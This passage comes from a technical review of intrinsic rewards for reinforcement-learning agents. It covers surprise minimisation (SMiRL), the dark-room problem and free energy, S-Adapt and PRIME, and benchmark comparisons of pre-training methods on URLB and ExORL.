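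Participants who found the 2-franc goal searched the longest and spent the most time in the random region. Their searches did not get shorter from the second round to the fifth. The data from these 21 people were 3.7 times as likely if there was no trend as if there was one, which is only moderate evidence. Some participants in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random region, although no better goal existed. The analysis excluded four people, three of them from the 4-franc group, who took more than three times their group's average number of actions. If these four were searching rather than inattentive, the published results understate how long people explored.

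The participants weren't simply lost. When asked to draw a map afterwards, 30 of the 57 correctly drew the whole route from the traps to the last state before the goal. For each link on that route, at least three quarters of all participants drew it correctly.

Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared four computer models of the participants' choices. Three had an intrinsic reward, one for novelty (how rarely a state had occurred), one for surprise and one for information gain. The fourth had none. The researchers fitted each model to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty model best explained the choices of most participants, and the information-gain model came second. The novelty model predicted just over 40% of choices in the first round and over 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

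Novelty can explain the persistent search because there are many random images. A hundred visits spread over 50 images average only about two per image, so every image still seems rare. An agent seeking information gain would lose interest once it learned that the buttons led to random images.

The experiment's random region was more like a television whose viewer keeps changing channels than a screen of static, so the results don't show that people would watch meaningless noise. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the region to endless scrolling on social media. The task had no penalty for extra clicks, and adding one might have shortened the searches. The researchers describe their models, which have about 30 parameters, as summaries of behaviour that may not reflect how people think.

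People seem to seek novelty, but that is not evidence that machines should. Participants who had found only the 2-franc goal had good reason to keep searching, but Modirshanechi and colleagues conclude that they explored the random region too much. In their simulations, agents that sought information gain explored less as they learned the environment's structure.

Hou and colleagues, however, cite a 2021 study of human exploration in support of rewarding learning progress. The two experiments' results may differ because people explore differently when looking for money than when free to choose what to learn. Either way, a machine's reward has to be judged by how well it works for the machine's purpose.

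## Whether an agent should seek surprise or avoid it

Most intrinsic rewards push an agent towards things that are new or hard to predict. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) instead proposed an agent that tries to make its experience as familiar as possible. They argue that seeking novelty works well in common test environments, which they call stable, because little happens there unless the agent causes it. In an unstable environment, weather, decay and other agents constantly cause unexpected events, so an agent that seeks novelty can find it by standing still and watching, while one that avoids surprise has to act on its surroundings. They point out that people make life more predictable by building homes and supplying them with water, food and electricity.

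### How SMiRL works

SMiRL stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, the agent clears its record of visited states.
2. It fits a density p_θ(s) to the states it has seen so far in the episode, where θ stands for the density's parameters.
3. It takes an action, reaches s' and receives r_int = log p_θ(s').
4. It adds s' to the record and fits the density again.
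5. After a batch of episodes, a standard algorithm updates the policy.

For the game *Tetris*, the density can be as simple as one probability for each cell of the board. If a cell has been empty in nine of the ten frames so far, finding it empty again gives a reward of log₂ 0.9, or −0.15 bits, and finding it filled gives −3.3 bits. A player who keeps clearing rows sees roughly the same low pile throughout, while a growing pile keeps filling cells that used to be empty.

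The policy receives θ and the number of steps so far along with the state, because the same board can earn different rewards depending on what came before it. This also lets the agent plan for changes in which states are familiar. In Berseth and colleagues' example, a robot that builds a shelter sees unfamiliar things at first, but after enough time indoors the shelter becomes familiar and each further step there brings little surprise.

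SMiRL reverses the sign of a data-based reward and restarts the density estimate in every episode. It therefore penalises states that have been rare in the episode, rather than states that a forward model fails to predict. The agent that walks around a ring of 1,024 rooms can predict every step, but SMiRL would still penalise it by about 10 bits per step in the long run, because it visits every room equally often.

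### What SMiRL agents learned

In *Tetris*, the SMiRL agent stopped losing after 3,000 rounds of training. It played about as well as an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing, probably because that penalty arrives only at the end, while SMiRL's reward arrives at every step. Agents trained with ICM and RND produced increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse. In two *VizDoom* scenarios, the SMiRL agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it. Novelty-seeking humanoids jumped off both the cliff and the pedestal.

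Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because they are unstable, so the results don't show that avoiding surprise works in general. They also proposed measuring instability by training one agent with SMiRL and another with RND, then adding the differences between each agent's state entropy and that of a random policy. The total is negative if an agent can lower entropy more than it can raise it. It was −43.4 for one of the *VizDoom* scenarios and −10.4 for *Tetris*, but +14.3 for the Atari game *Berzerk*. Most of the Atari games they examined didn't have a clearly negative total, and they expected SMiRL to do poorly on those.

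Even in an unstable environment, the agent may have to explore to learn how to make it calmer. In a maze called HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent, and a room they cannot enter lies behind doors that change position in every episode. An agent trained with SMiRL alone did not explore well enough to reach the room. With an added count-based novelty bonus, the agent learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early in the episode for much less later. The two rewards can be combined because SMiRL compares a state with those in the current episode, while a novelty bonus usually compares it with everything the agent has seen in training.

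SMiRL can also supplement a task reward. Adding it sped up learning to walk and reduced falls. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added SMiRL to the reward of an agent that manages energy demand, with a weight of 0.12, and energy use in the simulation became steadier.

### The dark room

Berseth and colleagues took their idea from the free-energy principle, a theory in neuroscience developed mainly by Karl Friston. According to this theory, living things persist by keeping their long-run average surprisal low. They cannot calculate surprisal directly, so they minimise free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprisal.

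The standard objection to minimizing surprise is that an agent could do so by finding a dark, silent room and staying there. Hunger would not necessarily drive it out. In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone borrow the philosopher Colin Klein's point that the hunger of someone lying in a dark room is easy to predict, since it gets steadily worse until they die. An agent that cares only about prediction error therefore has no reason to eat.

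Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed the dark-room problem in a 2012 paper written as a conversation. Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model. A dark room has a low entropy H(s), but the theory concerns the average surprisal under the agent's model m, which he writes H(s|m). Suppose an animal expects to be in darkness one moment in a thousand, and expects each of 16 daylight scenes about equally often. Each moment of darkness then has a surprisal of about 10 bits, and each moment of daylight only about 4, so the animal leaves. Cave animals stay in the dark because they have evolved to expect it.

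Thornton worries that this makes the theory true by definition, because for any behaviour, some model can be found that makes it unsurprising. Sun and Firestone compare the theory with B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it rewarding. Saying that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still doesn't explain why they dance.

This criticism matters less for an artificial agent, whose designer can specify the expectations in advance. But basic SMiRL starts with no expectations and learns what is normal from the current episode, so a dark room soon becomes normal. Berseth and colleagues also tried filling the record with chosen states before the episode began. When they used a *Tetris* board with a box or checkerboard pattern, the agent arranged its blocks to resemble it. Expectations supplied this way work as goals that someone has to choose.

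### Adding information gain

Another reply is that an agent should leave the dark room now so that it can predict better later. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, their 2020 answer to Sun and Firestone, argue that an agent minimising surprise over a long period has to reduce its uncertainty about the world, even if its prediction errors rise for a while. It does this by minimising expected free energy, which can be written approximately as

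expected free energy = −E[log p*(o)] − E[information gain]

where o is a future observation and p*(o) is how strongly the agent prefers, or expects, to observe it. The minus signs mean that the agent seeks both preferred observations and informative ones. If the dark room has nothing left to teach it and the corridor does, the second term favours the corridor.

It is doubtful that the information term follows from minimising surprise. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, who co-wrote that reply, examined the derivation in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020). When they extended free energy into the future in what they consider the most natural way, the resulting quantity discouraged exploration. Expected free energy is that quantity minus the information gain, so the term that gets the agent out of the dark room is an addition that needs its own justification. They propose starting instead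 from the divergence between predicted and desired futures, which does contain an exploratory term.

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, had used a divergence of this kind. They score a policy by how closely its likely outcomes match the desired ones:

value = −KL(p(outcome|policy)‖p*(outcome)) = H(outcome) + E[log p*(outcome)]

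Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent wants them all equally. A policy that always produces the same outcome has a value of 0 − 2 = −2 bits, while one that produces each a quarter of the time has a value of 2 − 2 = 0, so the agent prefers variety. If the agent instead gives one outcome a desired probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, always producing the most desired outcome has a value of −0.04 bits, and producing all four equally often has a value of about −3.

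This is the objective of State Marginal Matching, applied to final outcomes instead of all visited states. "Minimising surprise" in this sense can mean maximising entropy, whereas SMiRL minimises it. If all outcomes are equally preferred, this objective would also lead an agent to the noisy television.

*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) shows, with an implemented agent, that a designer can choose whether an agent seeks or avoids surprise. When exploring without a goal, the agent would choose the actions it expected to be least informative, which is the dark-room problem. Setting a scaling parameter made more informative actions more likely. The practical lesson for someone building an agent is to include information gain in the reward deliberately rather than expect it to emerge from avoiding surprise.

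### Letting the agent choose the direction

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) describes an agent that learns whether increasing or decreasing surprise suits its environment. Earlier methods alternated between the two on a fixed schedule. One used two players, one to increase surprise and one to decrease it. Another, Mixture of Surprises, gave a single agent a separate set of skills for each goal.

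Their method, S-Adapt, uses a bandit, a simple algorithm that repeatedly picks one of a few options and keeps track of how well each has paid. Before training, a random policy runs for a while to measure its state entropy, H_random. At the start of each episode, the bandit chooses whether the agent will be rewarded with log p_θ(s'), as in SMiRL, or with −log p_θ(s'). At the end it receives

feedback = |H_episode − H_random| / H_random

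The bandit scores each option by its average feedback, plus a bonus if it has rarely tried that option, and favours the higher score. If random behaviour gives 10 bits of entropy, and the agent can lower this to 6 but raise it only to 11, the feedback is 0.4 for lowering entropy and 0.1 for raising it. The bandit therefore settles on lowering it. The feedback measures how much the agent can influence its own entropy, so it is closer to a measure of control than of surprise.

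Hugessen and colleagues designed two grid worlds to test this. In Butterflies, the agent can make the grid calmer by catching butterflies that move at random. In Maze, only the agent moves, and it has to find a goal.

The agent that always avoided surprise caught butterflies but stood still in the maze. The agent that always sought surprise found the goal in the maze but avoided the butterflies, because uncaught butterflies keep the grid varied. S-Adapt chose to raise surprise in the maze and to lower it in *Tetris*, and succeeded in both. On a 32-by-32 Butterflies grid, it chose to lower surprise and caught more than half the butterflies.

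On a 10-by-10 grid, however, S-Adapt chose to raise surprise and avoided the butterflies. Even a random policy catches most of them on such a small grid, so catching the rest changes entropy no more than avoiding butterflies does. The same thing happened when Hugessen and colleagues filled the large grid densely with butterflies. At intermediate densities, the agent switched back and forth. The bandit worked as designed in every case, but the choice that changed entropy more was not always the one that caught butterflies.

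Results on simplified Atari games were similarly mixed. In *Freeway*, S-Adapt did about as well as an agent trained on the score. In *Space Invaders* and *Seaquest*, an agent trained on the score had about the same state entropy as a random agent, so neither raising nor lowering entropy is a good guide to playing them well.

### One objective for both directions

A bandit that changes the sign of the reward also changes the values the agent is trying to learn. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, look for a single objective that produces both behaviours. With θ now standing for the true dynamics, they propose to maximise

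U(s,a) = I(θ;s'|s,a) − λ·E_θ[H(s'|s,a,θ)]

The first term is the information gain about the dynamics, and the second is a penalty for noise, so the agent seeks surprise while it can learn from it and avoids whatever surprise remains. In the earlier example, the left button is wired to an unknown lamp and the right button is random. With λ = 0.5, the first press of the left button is worth 1 bit, and any press of the right button is worth −0.5. Once the agent knows which lamp the left button lights, pressing it is worth 0, which is still more than pressing the right one.

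Furutanpey and Dustdar say that the dark-room problem doesn't arise, because the agent has no incentive to seek low entropy for its own sake. This is true only while there is something to learn. When there is nothing to learn, sitting still in a quiet room scores 0, and no other action does better.

Their method, PRIME, does not calculate either term exactly. They first planned to measure information gain by the disagreement among five networks that estimate future returns, but the networks came to agree almost completely. A count does the work instead:

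V = κγ²·tanh²(1/√(N + 1))

where N is the number of times the agent has taken the action in similar circumstances, κ is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The bonus is about 0.23 on the first occasion and 0.004 after 99, and falls roughly as 1/N. This relies on Bellemare and colleagues' result that information gain is at most the inverse of the pseudo-count.

To compute the noise penalty, PRIME takes the largest of three estimates of how much the next state varies. It then subtracts part of the novelty expected over the next four steps, so that it penalizes noise less on the way to something new. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the remainder. PRIME freezes all the quantities that define the reward between updates, so that the learning algorithm has a fixed target.

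Furutanpey and Dustdar tested PRIME on 10-by-10 versions of Butterflies and Maze, starting Butterflies with six butterflies. They used the same settings for both and ran each method 15 times. The maze column gives the best success rate over any 20 consecutive episodes, averaged over the runs.

| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 2.29 | 0% |
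| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| Disagreement | 1.72 | 100% |
| RND | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 93% |

SMiRL failed in the maze and Disagreement caught fewer butterflies than a random policy, which is consistent with the argument for a single objective. But RND, which has no penalty for noise, did well on both grids. It caught slightly fewer butterflies than PRIME but was more reliable in the maze. Furutanpey and Dustdar did not test S-Adapt or Mixture of Surprises. SMiRL's modest score on Butterflies may be partly because they trained it for 250,000 steps, while Hugessen and colleagues trained it for 10 million.

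PRIME probably caught butterflies for a different reason than SMiRL did. Its count depends on the agent's position, its action and how many butterflies are left, but not on where they are. Each catch therefore puts the agent in circumstances it has encountered less often, and Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge that this was the main source of novelty. The agent was still seeking novelty, and catching butterflies counted as novel because of how the state was described. Late in training, the noise penalty could average at most about 0.002, compared with a count bonus of about 0.006. Furutanpey and Dustdar note that the butterflies disappear when caught, so neither grid tests whether PRIME avoids noise that persists.

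PRIME's success in the maze was also temporary, falling to 4% by the end of training, and success with the other intrinsic rewards collapsed similarly. This is expected under the objective once the maze holds nothing new. Furutanpey and Dustdar suggest saving the agent at its best point in training and fine-tuning it on a task, but finding that point by success rate requires knowing the task during pre-training.

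### Surprise across skills and within them

The skill objective, H(s) − H(s|z), combines the two directions in another way, by rewarding variety of states across skills and penalizing it within each one. In a house with four rooms, a SMiRL agent does best by staying in one room, which gives a state entropy of 0, and a data-based agent does best by dividing its time equally among all four, which gives 2 bits. An agent with four skills can use each one to stay in a different room, as a SMiRL agent would, so that together the skills cover the house as well as the data-based agent does.

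But the skill objective doesn't reward the agent for making its surroundings more predictable. Suppose each room has a lamp that flickers at random, adding 1 bit to the state, and the agent can switch it off. SMiRL rewards switching it off, because the surprisal in the room falls from 1 bit to 0. The skill objective is 3 − 1 = 2 bits with the lamps flickering and 2 − 0 = 2 bits with them off, because the flicker adds 1 bit to both terms and cancels out, as the television's noise did. An agent whose skills lead to different corners of the Butterflies grid could maximize the skill objective without catching any butterflies.

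## Which family helps most when a task arrives

To compare intrinsic rewards, researchers can pre-train agents with different rewards and see how well each then learns a task. Proofs about ideal agents don't settle which reward is most useful in practice, because real agents learn imperfectly and for a limited time. Before 2021, comparisons of pre-trained agents meant little because each method came with its own learning algorithm, tasks and scoring. Laskin and colleagues built the URLB benchmark to remove these differences.

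### Eight rewards, one learning algorithm

URLB has three simulated robots with four tasks each. The Walker, a two-legged body that moves only in a vertical plane, has to stand, walk, run or flip. The four-legged Quadruped has to stand, walk, run or jump, and the Jaco arm has to reach one of four places. The eight methods differ only in their intrinsic reward. They all use the same learning algorithm, which trains an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate future reward.

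A score of 100% means that, after 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, the agent did as well as one trained on the task with its extrinsic reward for two million steps. Laskin and colleagues tested every method on every task with ten random seeds, both from images and from states (exact positions and speeds). They also fine-tuned agents saved at four points during pre-training, for about 8,000 runs in all.

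No method solved the benchmark. After two million steps of pre-training, the best ones reached 40–70%. APT and ProtoRL, which reward state entropy, did best when learning from states, and ICM, which rewards prediction error, did best when learning from images. The competence-based methods did worse than both other families.

Several of the same researchers later repeated the tests from states. In *CIC*, Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022) ran the benchmark's code for all eight methods and added their own, Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC). Their task scores give the following averages, as percentages of the reference.

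| Method | Family in URLB | Walker | Quadruped | Jaco arm | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | – | 69 | 28 | 49 | 49 |
| ICM | Knowledge | 59 | 20 | 49 | 43 |
| Disagreement | Knowledge | 50 | 43 | 60 | 51 |
| RND | Knowledge | 69 | 67 | 53 | 63 |
| APT | Data | 73 | 78 | 45 | 66 |
| ProtoRL | Data | 68 | 59 | 67 | 65 |
| State Marginal Matching | Competence | 71 | 11 | 21 | 35 |
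| DIAYN | Competence | 45 | 71 | 15 | 44 |
| APS | Competence | 51 | 48 | 38 | 46 |
| CIC | Disputed | 82 | 73 | 74 | 76 |

Four of the eight original methods did worse overall than no pre-training. Pre-training helped most on the Quadruped, where an agent that starts untrained achieves little in 100,000 steps. The Walker is easier, which left much less room for improvement.

Results vary widely around the family averages. DIAYN did nearly as well as APT on the Quadruped but was the worst method on the arm. The averages also depend on which family includes State Marginal Matching. URLB counts it as competence-based, but its reward adds up to state entropy. Moving it to the data-based family lowers that family's average from about 65% to 55%, barely above the 52% for knowledge-based methods. The competence-based average rises only from 42% to 45% and remains the lowest.

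The length of pre-training matters too. Laskin and colleagues plotted scores against pre-training time for each family on each robot, from states and from images. In 9 of the 18 plots, longer pre-training failed to raise scores or lowered them, which they considered potentially the biggest drawback of current methods. For example, when ProtoRL learned from images, its score on the Walker's running task was 135 after 100,000 steps of pre-training but 87 after two million. Disagreement's score on the same task rose from 57 to 154.

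APS, a competence-based method, declined even more. After 100,000 steps of pre-training from states, it scored highest of the eight methods on eight of the twelve tasks. It averaged about 74% of the reference, compared with 46% after two million steps in the later rerun. At least for APS, the lag appeared only with longer pre-training.

### Blaming the estimator

In the benchmark paper, Laskin and colleagues suspected that the competence-based methods had too few skills. DIAYN had 16, and a robot can make that many recognisable by lying on the ground in a different pose for each. Episodes in URLB last a fixed number of steps, so the robot has no reason to get up. DIAYN had earlier succeeded in OpenAI Gym, a collection of environments in which an episode ends when the robot loses its balance.

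The CIC paper tests how much this rule matters on Hopper, a one-legged robot. It compares DIAYN and ICM with an agent that receives a constant reward of 1 at every step. In the Gym version, DIAYN earned more task reward than ICM, but the constant-reward agent earned the most. It had learned to stand and balance, because that was the only way to keep collecting its constant reward. In DeepMind Control, the simulator that URLB uses, episodes always last 1,000 steps, and both DIAYN and the constant-reward agent earned almost no task reward, while ICM earned some.

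Ending an episode at a fall therefore leaks information about the task. DIAYN can readily use this information because its reward includes a constant that rewards staying alive. The test used one robot, and task reward only loosely measures how varied the behaviour is, but the finding is a good reason to distrust skill-discovery results from environments that end episodes this way.

Laskin and colleagues concluded in the CIC paper that the mutual-information objective was sound and that the usual ways of estimating it were at fault. They wanted an estimator that rewards variety explicitly and can tell apart a very large number of skills. Writing τ for a transition (s, s'), CIC works as follows:

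1. The agent draws a skill z, a list of 64 numbers between 0 and 1, and follows it for 50 steps.
2. One network turns each transition into features, and another does the same for each skill.
3. The score f(τ, z) measures how closely the two sets of features point in the same direction.
4. Both networks train to pick out, from a batch of N transitions, the one that a given skill produced.
5. The agent's reward is the average log distance from the transition's features to those of its nearest neighbours.

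Step 4 minimises the contrastive loss

loss = −log [exp f(τ_i, z_i) / Σ_j exp f(τ_j, z_i)]

Suppose the batch has four transitions. If all four score the same, the correct one gets a probability of 1/4 and the loss is 2 bits. If the correct one scores 2 and the others 0, its probability is 7.39/10.39, or 0.71, and the loss is 0.49 bits. On average, log N minus the loss, where N is the batch size, is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and transitions, so here the estimate is 1.51 bits. The estimate can't exceed log N, which is 10 bits for CIC's batches of 1,024. DIAYN's 16 skills limit the mutual information to 4 bits.

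Step 5 uses the same particle estimator as APT, applied to transitions instead of single states. At the start of fine-tuning, the agent spends 4,000 steps looking for a good skill. It sets all 64 numbers in the skill to the same value, tries values from 0 to 1, and keeps the one that earns the most reward. It then trains the networks for the remaining 96,000 steps with that skill fixed.

The main results use the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. CIC scored 77%, compared with 43% for APS, the best earlier competence-based method, and 65% for ProtoRL, the best earlier method of any kind. CIC was also the only method that did well on all three robots.

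The mutual information objective may still be part of the problem. An example in the CIC paper's appendix confirms that a few skills can maximize mutual information without spreading out, however well the agent estimates it. CIC did do better with larger skill vectors, performing badly with fewer than ten numbers and best with 64. But that test measured the agent's task reward before fine-tuning, and it doesn't show that a better estimate of mutual information caused the improvement.

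### Whether CIC is competence-based

CIC's reward contains no term for the skill z, so the agent receives z as an input but is not rewarded for making it recognisable. Laskin and colleagues tried adding such terms on the eight Walker and Quadruped tasks. CIC averaged 78% with the entropy reward alone and 62% when the discriminator's score was added. Two other skill terms gave 71% and 77%. They concluded that the discriminator is mainly useful for learning features, and described CIC as "effectively a skill-conditioned APT agent with a contrastive discriminator".

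Yang and colleagues class CIC as data-based and tested it in a maze with ten skills. CIC's agent covered the whole maze and had the highest state entropy of the methods they compared, but its skills overlapped so much that the mutual information between skills and states was far lower than for the other methods. DIAYN and DADS learned skills that were easy to tell apart but never reached the far side of the maze.

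Yang and colleagues attribute the overlap to how CIC's two parts interact. The contrastive loss gives transitions from the same skill similar features, so a transition's nearest neighbours often come from its own skill. The reward then pushes those neighbours apart, which spreads each skill over more of the maze and raises H(s|z), the term that a competence-based objective is meant to keep low.

CIC is data-based if judged by the quantity it rewards. Its skills still matter because they shape the features in which the agent measures entropy. In a test on the Quadruped, removing the contrastive loss made the policy collapse. CIC's success is therefore better evidence for learning features from skills than for rewarding recognisable skills.

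BeCL, the method Yang and colleagues propose, is a better test of the competence-based idea because its reward does depend on the skill. It compares a state s₁ with a state s₂ from another run of the same skill, and with states s_j from other skills:

r_int = exp(φ(s₁)ᵀφ(s₂)/κ) / Σ_j exp(φ(s₁)ᵀφ(s_j)/κ)

The sum includes s₂, the features φ have length 1, and κ is 0.5. If s₁ and s₂ have identical features and three states from other skills have features at right angles to them, the reward is 7.39/10.39, or 0.71. If all five states have the same features, the reward is 0.25. The agent gets a higher reward when each skill leads to similar states every time and different skills lead to different states.

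Yang and colleagues argue that this objective avoids the ceiling on skill discovery. Assuming that both states contain the same information about the skill, they write

I(s₁;s₂) = I(s;z) + I(s₁;s₂|z)

The first term is the usual skill objective, which can't exceed H(z), and the second would add to it. But if the two runs are independent once the skill is fixed, neither gives any further information about the other, so the second term is zero and the total still can't exceed H(z). BeCL's wider coverage probably comes from the way contrastive training spreads out the features rather than from a higher maximum.

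BeCL matched CIC on URLB, with an interquartile mean of 75.4% to CIC's 75.2%. It used only 16 skills, as DIAYN did in the benchmark, and didn't search for a good skill before fine-tuning. This supports Laskin and colleagues' view that competence-based methods need not lag behind the other families, but suggests that they don't need a very large set of skills.

### Scores since 2022

URLB scores for agents that learn from states have risen only slightly. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) reports 77.4% for its skill-discovery method, SD3, against 75.4% for BeCL, 75.2% for CIC and 67.7% for APT. METRA scored 61.0%, even though its skills cover long distances. Many of URLB's tasks, such as standing or reaching a nearby point, don't require the robot to go far.

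The order of the families clearly depends on how the agents use their skills during fine-tuning, which has nothing to do with the intrinsic reward. *AMPED* (2025) compares several methods, with each skill-based agent drawing a skill at random and changing it every 50 steps instead of searching for a good one. AMPED's own method, which combines rewards for exploration and for distinct skills, beat APT by 9.7%, CIC by 15.0% and BeCL by 18.0%. These margins put APT, which has no skills, ahead of both CIC and BeCL, although it was well behind them in the other comparisons. Constantly changing skills may be an unfair handicap, since the agent has to learn the task under every skill.

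Researchers still disagree about which family CIC belongs to. *AMPED* calls it an entropy-maximisation method, while *SEMDICE* (2025) calls it competence-based. SEMDICE, a newer state-entropy method, did better on URLB than the knowledge-based methods and the other state-entropy methods, but worse than CIC. Whether this result suggests that skills or entropy help most therefore depends on whether CIC is counted as competence-based or data-based. *SEMDICE* attributes CIC's advantage to its learned features, which could also be added to SEMDICE.

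The form of the pre-trained policy may matter as much as the reward. *Exploratory Diffusion Policy for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Ying, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual policy chooses one action in each state and adds a little noise. An agent may explore a whole maze during pre-training and still end up with a policy that follows roughly one path. In the paper's maze, RND produced such a policy, although the data it collected covered about as much ground as data from skill-based methods.

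They replaced this policy with a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action over several steps and can represent many different behaviours at once. The agent also earns a reward where the diffusion policy fits its past actions badly. On 16 tasks (URLB's twelve and four for Hopper), this method beat the exploration methods they tested and was competitive with CIC. A version with only the RND reward still beat ordinary RND on all four Quadruped tasks. Both agents received the same reward during pre-training, so the difference came from the diffusion policy or its new fine-tuning procedure.

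### World models and learning from images

The largest improvement came on the image version of the benchmark. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) gave the agent a world model, which compresses images into a short hidden state and predicts how the agent's actions will change it. The actor and critic then learn from sequences that the world model generates.

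| Agent | Intrinsic reward in pre-training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Without a world model | None | 18% |
| Without a world model | Disagreement | 39% |
| With a world model | None | 28% |
| With a world model | Disagreement among predictions of features | 77% |
| With a world model and better fine-tuning | Disagreement among predictions of features | 89% |
| With a world model and better fine-tuning | Latent Bayesian Surprise | 94% |

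Rajeswar and colleagues took the 39% from URLB's results and called Disagreement the best method for learning from images, whereas Laskin and colleagues had named ICM. Both methods are knowledge-based. Rajeswar and colleagues scored their world-model agents against a world-model agent that had practised each task for two million steps, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable with URLB's. Even so, pre-training with Disagreement clearly helped more with a world model, adding 48 points compared with 21 without one.

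Better fine-tuning then added 12 points, while changing the reward added only 5. The final reward, Latent Bayesian Surprise, measures how much each new image changes the model's belief about the hidden state. A noisy television would change that belief at every step, but URLB has nothing like one, so the benchmark doesn't test this weakness.

They attribute the gain to the world model, which stays useful when the reward changes because the robot's legs obey the same physics whether it is exploring or learning to run. The critic has learned to predict intrinsic reward, which is a poor guide to the reward for a task. When they tested which parts to keep for fine-tuning, keeping the world model helped most, and keeping the old critic consistently hurt performance. This may also explain why longer pre-training so often failed to help in URLB, where every agent starts fine-tuning with its old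 critic.

The old actor helped slightly on the Walker and a great deal on the Quadruped, but it hurt performance on the arm. The walking robots are rewarded for almost any progress, so an actor that moves energetically is a good start. The arm is rewarded only near its target, and an actor trained to explore tends to carry it far away. Rajeswar and colleagues confirmed this by varying the size of the rewarded area and finding that the old actor hurt more when the area was smaller. Their final method therefore keeps the actor for the walking robots and discards it for the arm.

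The agent also plans before each action. It simulates 512 sequences of five actions, plus some from the actor, then keeps the 64 with the highest predicted return and uses them to generate better sequences, repeating this 12 times. Planning improved the average score on every robot.

With a world model, all three families improved as pre-training went on. Knowledge-based and data-based rewards did better on the Walker and the Quadruped, while competence-based rewards and random actions did better on the arm. When agents learned from states without a world model, the competence-based method DIAYN was the worst of all the methods on the arm, so a family's ranking on one robot can reverse when the rest of the agent changes.

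### What a fine-tuning score can measure

A fine-tuning score is a useful measure of how well an agent performs a task after a short period of practice. It is much weaker evidence about the intrinsic reward, because it also depends on the policy, the choice of skill and the parts of the agent kept after pre-training. URLB's original comparison is fair because it held these constant, but a shared setup, such as reusing the critic, can still suit some methods better than others.

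The benchmark also keeps the robot and its surroundings almost identical in pre-training and fine-tuning. Rajeswar and colleagues call this a main limitation, since it makes learning a world model easier. They therefore fine-tuned their agent to walk with delayed and noisy controls and with legs of different lengths. The pre-trained agent still did better than one trained from scratch for the same 100,000 steps. With mild or moderate changes to the Quadruped, it also beat an agent trained on the altered robot for a million steps. But they didn't compare the families under these conditions.

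Scores after a short practice period also reflect two abilities, finding the task's reward and learning to earn it. To separate them, Rajeswar and colleagues had some agents learn to predict the task's reward during pre-training, while still exploring only for intrinsic reward. This made little difference for the walking robots but helped with the arm. A low score on the arm may therefore mean that the agent can move the arm but hasn't found the reward.

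The results could also change with longer fine-tuning. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) fine-tuned agents on 2,048 environments outside URLB, with budgets of up to a billion steps. Agents that had pre-trained on goals they set themselves stayed ahead of both DIAYN and agents with no pre-training. Pre-training on self-set goals is competence-based motivation in Oudeyer and Kaplan's original sense, and URLB includes no method of that kind.

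Some recent work drops fine-tuning and tests whether an agent can perform a task as soon as it knows the reward. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs this test from images with URLB's robots, using data that RND, APT, ProtoRL and APS collected. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) runs a similar test in ten environments, and its method matched or beat earlier ones in five. It also notes that earlier papers reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks, so the rankings still disagree without fine-tuning.

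## Comparisons by coverage, data and world models

Srinivas and Abbeel list five aims of pre-training: fast fine-tuning, competence, zero-shot performance (doing well on a task without practice), wide data coverage and an accurate dynamics model. Skill rewards train competence directly, but they add that an agent might also become competent in a second phase, starting from data with wide coverage or from a very good dynamics model. If so, a test right after pre-training underrates methods whose benefits come later.

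Each aim needs its own test, and coverage needs two: one for the data the agent collects and one for its final policy. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) compared RND, Active Pre-Training (APT), State Marginal Matching and Contrastive Intrinsic Control in small grid worlds. Several of these methods reached varied states over all of training, but their individual policies often stayed in one small area.

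The aims also overlap. In a robotics experiment, *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) trained a dynamics model on 200 expert demonstrations plus 1,000 attempts by a robot policy. The attempts came either from early in the policy's training, when its behaviour was more varied, or from the end. On both tasks, the model trained on the more varied data predicted new episodes more accurately at every time span tested. This supports the idea that coverage helps an agent learn how the world works, although the experiment didn't involve intrinsic rewards.

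### Testing the collected data

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, proposed a test that discards everything the agent learned and keeps only its data. The test, called ExORL, has three steps:

1. An agent explores for a million steps with an intrinsic reward and stores every transition (s, a, s').
2. A program calculates the task's reward for each stored transition.
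3. A new agent learns the task from the labelled data alone, without acting in the environment.

One dataset can serve many tasks because only the labels change. Yarats and colleagues collected data with URLB's eight methods and with random actions, then tried five learning algorithms on it, with ten random seeds.

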